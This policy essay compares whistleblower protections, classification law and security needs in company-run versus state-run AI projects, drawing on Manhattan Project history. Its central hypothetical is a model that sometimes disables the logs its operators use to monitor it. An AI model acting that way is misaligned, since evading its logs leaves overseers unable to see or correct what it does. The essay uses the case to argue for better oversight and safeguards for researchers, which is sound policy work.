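Suppose a researcher at a company in San Francisco is testing a model due for release to customers in three weeks. She finds that the model sometimes switches off the logs its operators use to monitor it during long tasks, and she cannot tell why.

Under today's company rules, a researcher would probably know a model's release date, because her colleagues are preparing for it. She would also know roughly how customers will use the model, and therefore how much harm it could do unmonitored. The main exception would be use on classified networks.

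She could tell her manager, use the internal channel or write to the Attorney General without asking anyone's permission. SB 53 would protect her only if her job involved such risks and she had reasonable cause to think the danger was catastrophic. A missing log might not meet that test, so she might be reporting without that protection. Her manager could ignore the report, and the whistleblower rules would not delay the release.

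If she resigned, she could say publicly that she considered the model unsafe. Her confidentiality agreement would probably keep her from publishing the test results, although a 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected legal violation. She would risk losing her job and some of her shares, and she could be sued.

In a state-run project, the same researcher would test models, so under need-to-know rules she would see the test results but not the deployment plan. The model might be intended to summarize reports for an office or to run cyberattacks with little supervision. The missing logs would matter far more in the second case, so she could not judge how serious her finding was. Unlike a physicist measuring neutrons in 1945, a safety researcher needs to know what a model will be allowed to do. Keeping this from her would damage the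 project's work, as ignorance of nuclear physics did at Oak Ridge. A sensible manager might therefore make an exception for her, but she would have no right to one.

She could report the fault to her supervisor but could not discuss it with a colleague in another compartment, a lawyer without a clearance or the California Attorney General. SB 53 would be of little use anyway, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

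If an intelligence agency ran the project, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 would let her take her complaint to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If both officials used all their time, the committees would hear about the fault on the day the model went into use.

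The delay could also be longer. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, on the Justice Department's advice that the law did not require him to forward it. The committees still received it, about three weeks late and after a public dispute, whereas Szilard's petition had no deadline and ended up in a secret file.

After leaving, the researcher would probably have to submit anything she wrote about the project to the government for prepublication review. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets. The researcher could still call the project reckless, but readers would have to trust her without seeing the test results.

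If she gave the results to a newspaper, she could go to prison. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that officials often use administrative penalties for leaks instead of prosecuting, because a trial might reveal more secrets. She would more likely lose her clearance, as Oppenheimer did. If the project had absorbed the leading companies, no other employer in the country could offer her the same work. Federal law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, but she might not be allowed to see the evidence behind the decision. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of a clearance decision.

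In some ways she would be better off in the state-run project. Members of the intelligence committees could lawfully see all her evidence, including material a company would call a trade secret. An official above the project could also stop the deployment at once, without worrying about disappointing investors. These advantages depend on her report reaching someone willing to act on it.

She would also find it harder to organize with her colleagues. Opinions about AI policy are not secret, so in principle they could still sign a letter like *Pacing the Frontier*. But they would first have to find each other across compartments, and security officers might object that the list of names revealed who worked on the project. The Atomic Energy Commission stretched secrecy in a similar way with its telegram of 1950.

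### Whether the government can classify AI research

A state-run project could apply most of these rules to its own staff without a new law. The government would own or control the information, and the staff would sign secrecy agreements to get their jobs. The law is much less clear for people outside the project, such as a professor who discovers a cheaper way to train models.

Mark and Scher argue that stopping her from publishing would be a "classic prior restraint". Labeling her method secret would not restrict her speech until the government enforced the label, for example by asking a court to forbid her paper. The government would then have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, the standard from the Pentagon Papers case.

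They doubt that a court would accept speculative risks as proof, even if the feared outcome was human extinction. When they wrote in September 2025, AI had not demonstrated destructive power comparable to the bomb's. The encryption weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 would give officials better evidence, but only in cases about papers on that subject. A cheaper training method could hurt people only after several further steps.

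The government also lacks the authority to classify such research. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher are confident that controlling AI is such a question. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to support an order on AI safety, but that law is meant to secure supplies for national defense, so it is a poor basis for suppressing papers.

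The Atomic Energy Act shows that Congress can write a law of this kind, and Mark and Scher call it a ready precedent. It is weaker evidence that courts would uphold one, because only one trial judge has enforced the born-secret rule against a publisher, in the *Progressive* case. The Act also covered a narrower field than a ban on "all data concerning" frontier AI, which would include a good deal of statistics and much of the software industry.

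The law may treat a model differently from research about it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not a model's weights, which only instruct a machine. If so, the government could bar a company from releasing a dangerous model and still leave its staff free to describe the danger. Their view is far from settled law, since it rests partly on an opinion in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case that the appeals court later withdrew.

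They consider a licensing system for models easier to defend than secret research. Officials would need clear standards and would have to decide promptly. If they refused a license, the developer could go to court, where the government would have to justify the refusal. The secret review of new models, which began in 2026, would be hard to defend on these terms if it became compulsory.

Mark and Scher also want Congress to exempt both systems from some of the usual rule-making steps, because reviews and public comments can take many months. The exemption would help the rules keep up with the technology, but it would also take away researchers' best chance to object before the rules applied to them. Scientists used a similar opportunity in 1945 to defeat the May-Johnson bill.

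### The case for secrecy

A spy who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it, whereas one who stole the design of the atomic bomb still had to find a way to make plutonium. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Harris and Harris point out that the victim immediately loses its lead in training, while the thief can spend the money he saved on improving the model.

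Methods are even easier to steal. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert could explain some of them to another in ten minutes, and that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient. Harris and Harris cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that achieved a gain of that size with three fairly simple techniques. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone access and copy the company's most valuable model. He said managers knew about the flaws but did not fix them for months.

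Secrecy could also help safety researchers. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a lead of one or two years would have time to stop and investigate a worrying result, while a lead of one or two months would be too short. The researcher who found the missing logs would then have her own reason to want strict security, since a theft might leave no time to fix the fault. Companies are unlikely to provide enough security on their own, because a firm that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for security falls behind its competitors, even if the country would be better off if every firm accepted it. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal a private company's model weights if it made this its top priority, even after a crash effort to protect them.

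This is a persuasive case for guarding weights and unpublished methods, and for government help in doing so. It does not justify keeping the deployment plan from the people who test the model, or hiding a failed safety test from the public. Learning that an American model disables its logs would not help a foreign laboratory build a better model. Secrecy is justified for the exact instructions that trigger the fault, because an attacker could use them until someone repaired it.

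The government could also choose something between current practice and a sealed project in the desert. Even Aschenbrenner admires trading firms that protect secrets an employee could give away in an hour. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a nonprofit effort to plan defenses against hostile states, with more than 50 participants from companies, national security and other fields. RAND, a policy research institute, has defined five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. It treats compartmentalization as a core principle but also examines the burdens that higher levels place on an organization. A project could use graded levels to reserve the strictest rules for the few methods that need them.

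### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Politicians and researchers often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and in 2025 the US Energy Secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting policy. She accepts that both technologies give individuals enormous responsibility, since a president can order a nuclear launch and a chief executive can release a model. But a released model does its damage later, through the people who misuse it, and she cites experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a powerful general capability to the public. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, adds that equating AI with a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

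How much secrecy can achieve depends mostly on the number of competitors. In 2026, unlike in 1945, several American companies had the necessary knowledge, and by some estimates Chinese models were only months behind. The US government cannot classify what a Chinese laboratory discovers independently. Secrecy might therefore gain the United States only a few months, although Aschenbrenner would say those months could be decisive.

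Much of the underlying research is also public, because leading companies published most of their methods until a few years ago. The same was true of nuclear physics in 1940, so public research alone does not make secrecy pointless. The bigger difference from nuclear weapons work is that AI, like cryptography, does not depend on a scarce material like uranium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent, but Mark and Scher note that people can share AI research, and even begin developing AI, on a personal computer.

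Companies also sell access to their models, and a rival can collect many of a model's answers and train a new model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy the logic of the public models behind the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems. To prevent this, a state-run project would have to keep its best models off the market.

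The models would also make it harder to maintain compartments within the project. If engineers trained one on documents from every compartment, anyone who could question it might learn things that Groves's rules would have kept from them. Officials could build a separate model for each compartment or let only a few people use the best one. Either choice would deprive some researchers of a tool they depend on.

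Automation could further reduce the staff's influence. Scientists had influence in 1945 partly because the government still needed them to build reactors and bombs. Aschenbrenner remarks in a footnote that the head of an AI company could attempt a coup without employees' cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them. One researcher told Harris and Harris that OpenAI's inner circle might eventually be just its president, Greg Brockman. Security officers would welcome a smaller staff because it would include fewer potential spies, but it would also include fewer people who could notice a danger, refuse to continue or go to Congress. AI agents leave records of their work, which could partly make up for this if investigators had the right to read them.

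The comparison with the Manhattan Project is most useful for asking who learns how the government will use the technology. An article in Common Dreams opposes a second Manhattan Project on the grounds that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent. Secrecy did keep the dissent from the public until it was too late, but the scientists' main arguments reached some of Truman's advisers. An AI researcher's warning might likewise reach the right officials without changing their decision.

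### Safeguards for researchers

The most useful safeguard would probably be a scientific panel that sees every deployment plan and can question the people who tested the model, because a right to report dangers does little for researchers who don't know that anyone plans to deploy it. Officials chose every member of the Scientific Panel in 1945. The staff of an AI project could elect some of its panel's members, and the panel could send minority opinions directly to Congress.

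Panel members might have conflicts of interest. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about Cold War experts who advised the government, campaigned publicly for arms control and worked privately for weapons makers. An AI panel would need strict rules on outside income, which would exclude some of the best-informed candidates.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would also let technical staff start an emergency pause. The researcher in San Francisco could then have delayed the deployment herself, which neither company rules nor classification allows. Managers would worry about false alarms in the middle of a race. Requiring the panel to confirm or end the pause after a few days would meet most of that objection.

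Inspectors general with clearances already exist and can demand documents that a panel might never hear about. But they depend on the President for their jobs, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once in January 2025. They also need staff who understand AI well enough to tell a serious fault from a trivial one.

Researchers therefore need a protected route to Congress that bypasses the head of the project. Harris and Harris want overseers to talk to technical staff directly and constantly, because they heard that companies use their policy teams to filter what officials learn. They also propose a duty to report, which would let a nervous employee say she was following the rules, not defying her managers. The route should lead to more than one committee, since the members who oversee a secret program may also be its strongest supporters, as McMahon was with the hydrogen bomb.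 Congress could also forbid deployment until the committees have received any unresolved safety complaints, so that officials would gain nothing by withholding them.

Deadlines for declassification would let the public judge these decisions while they still mattered. Most of the General Advisory Committee's advice on the hydrogen bomb became public decades too late for that. AI models can become outdated within a year or two, so a deadline of about a year would be reasonable for most findings. Officials could extend it if a fault remained dangerous, but they would have to give the panel their reasons in writing. The same deadlines could apply to policy documents. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 has a classified annex.

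Some safety findings include working instructions for an attack, so a complete ban on classifying them would go too far. Congress could require a public summary of what the model did, how serious the problem was and whether anyone had fixed it, and let officials classify the steps for reproducing it. Such lines are hard to draw, as the scientists who supported the McMahon bill found. But a mistake would usually matter less than with a bomb design, because engineers can often repair a model once they know about the fault.

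Someone outside the project would have to check that the summaries were honest. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* suggests giving academic researchers access to frontier models in secure rooms, with audit laptops without USB ports or printer connections. An academic with a job elsewhere could compare a summary with the full results, and would risk much less than a project employee by calling the summary misleading.
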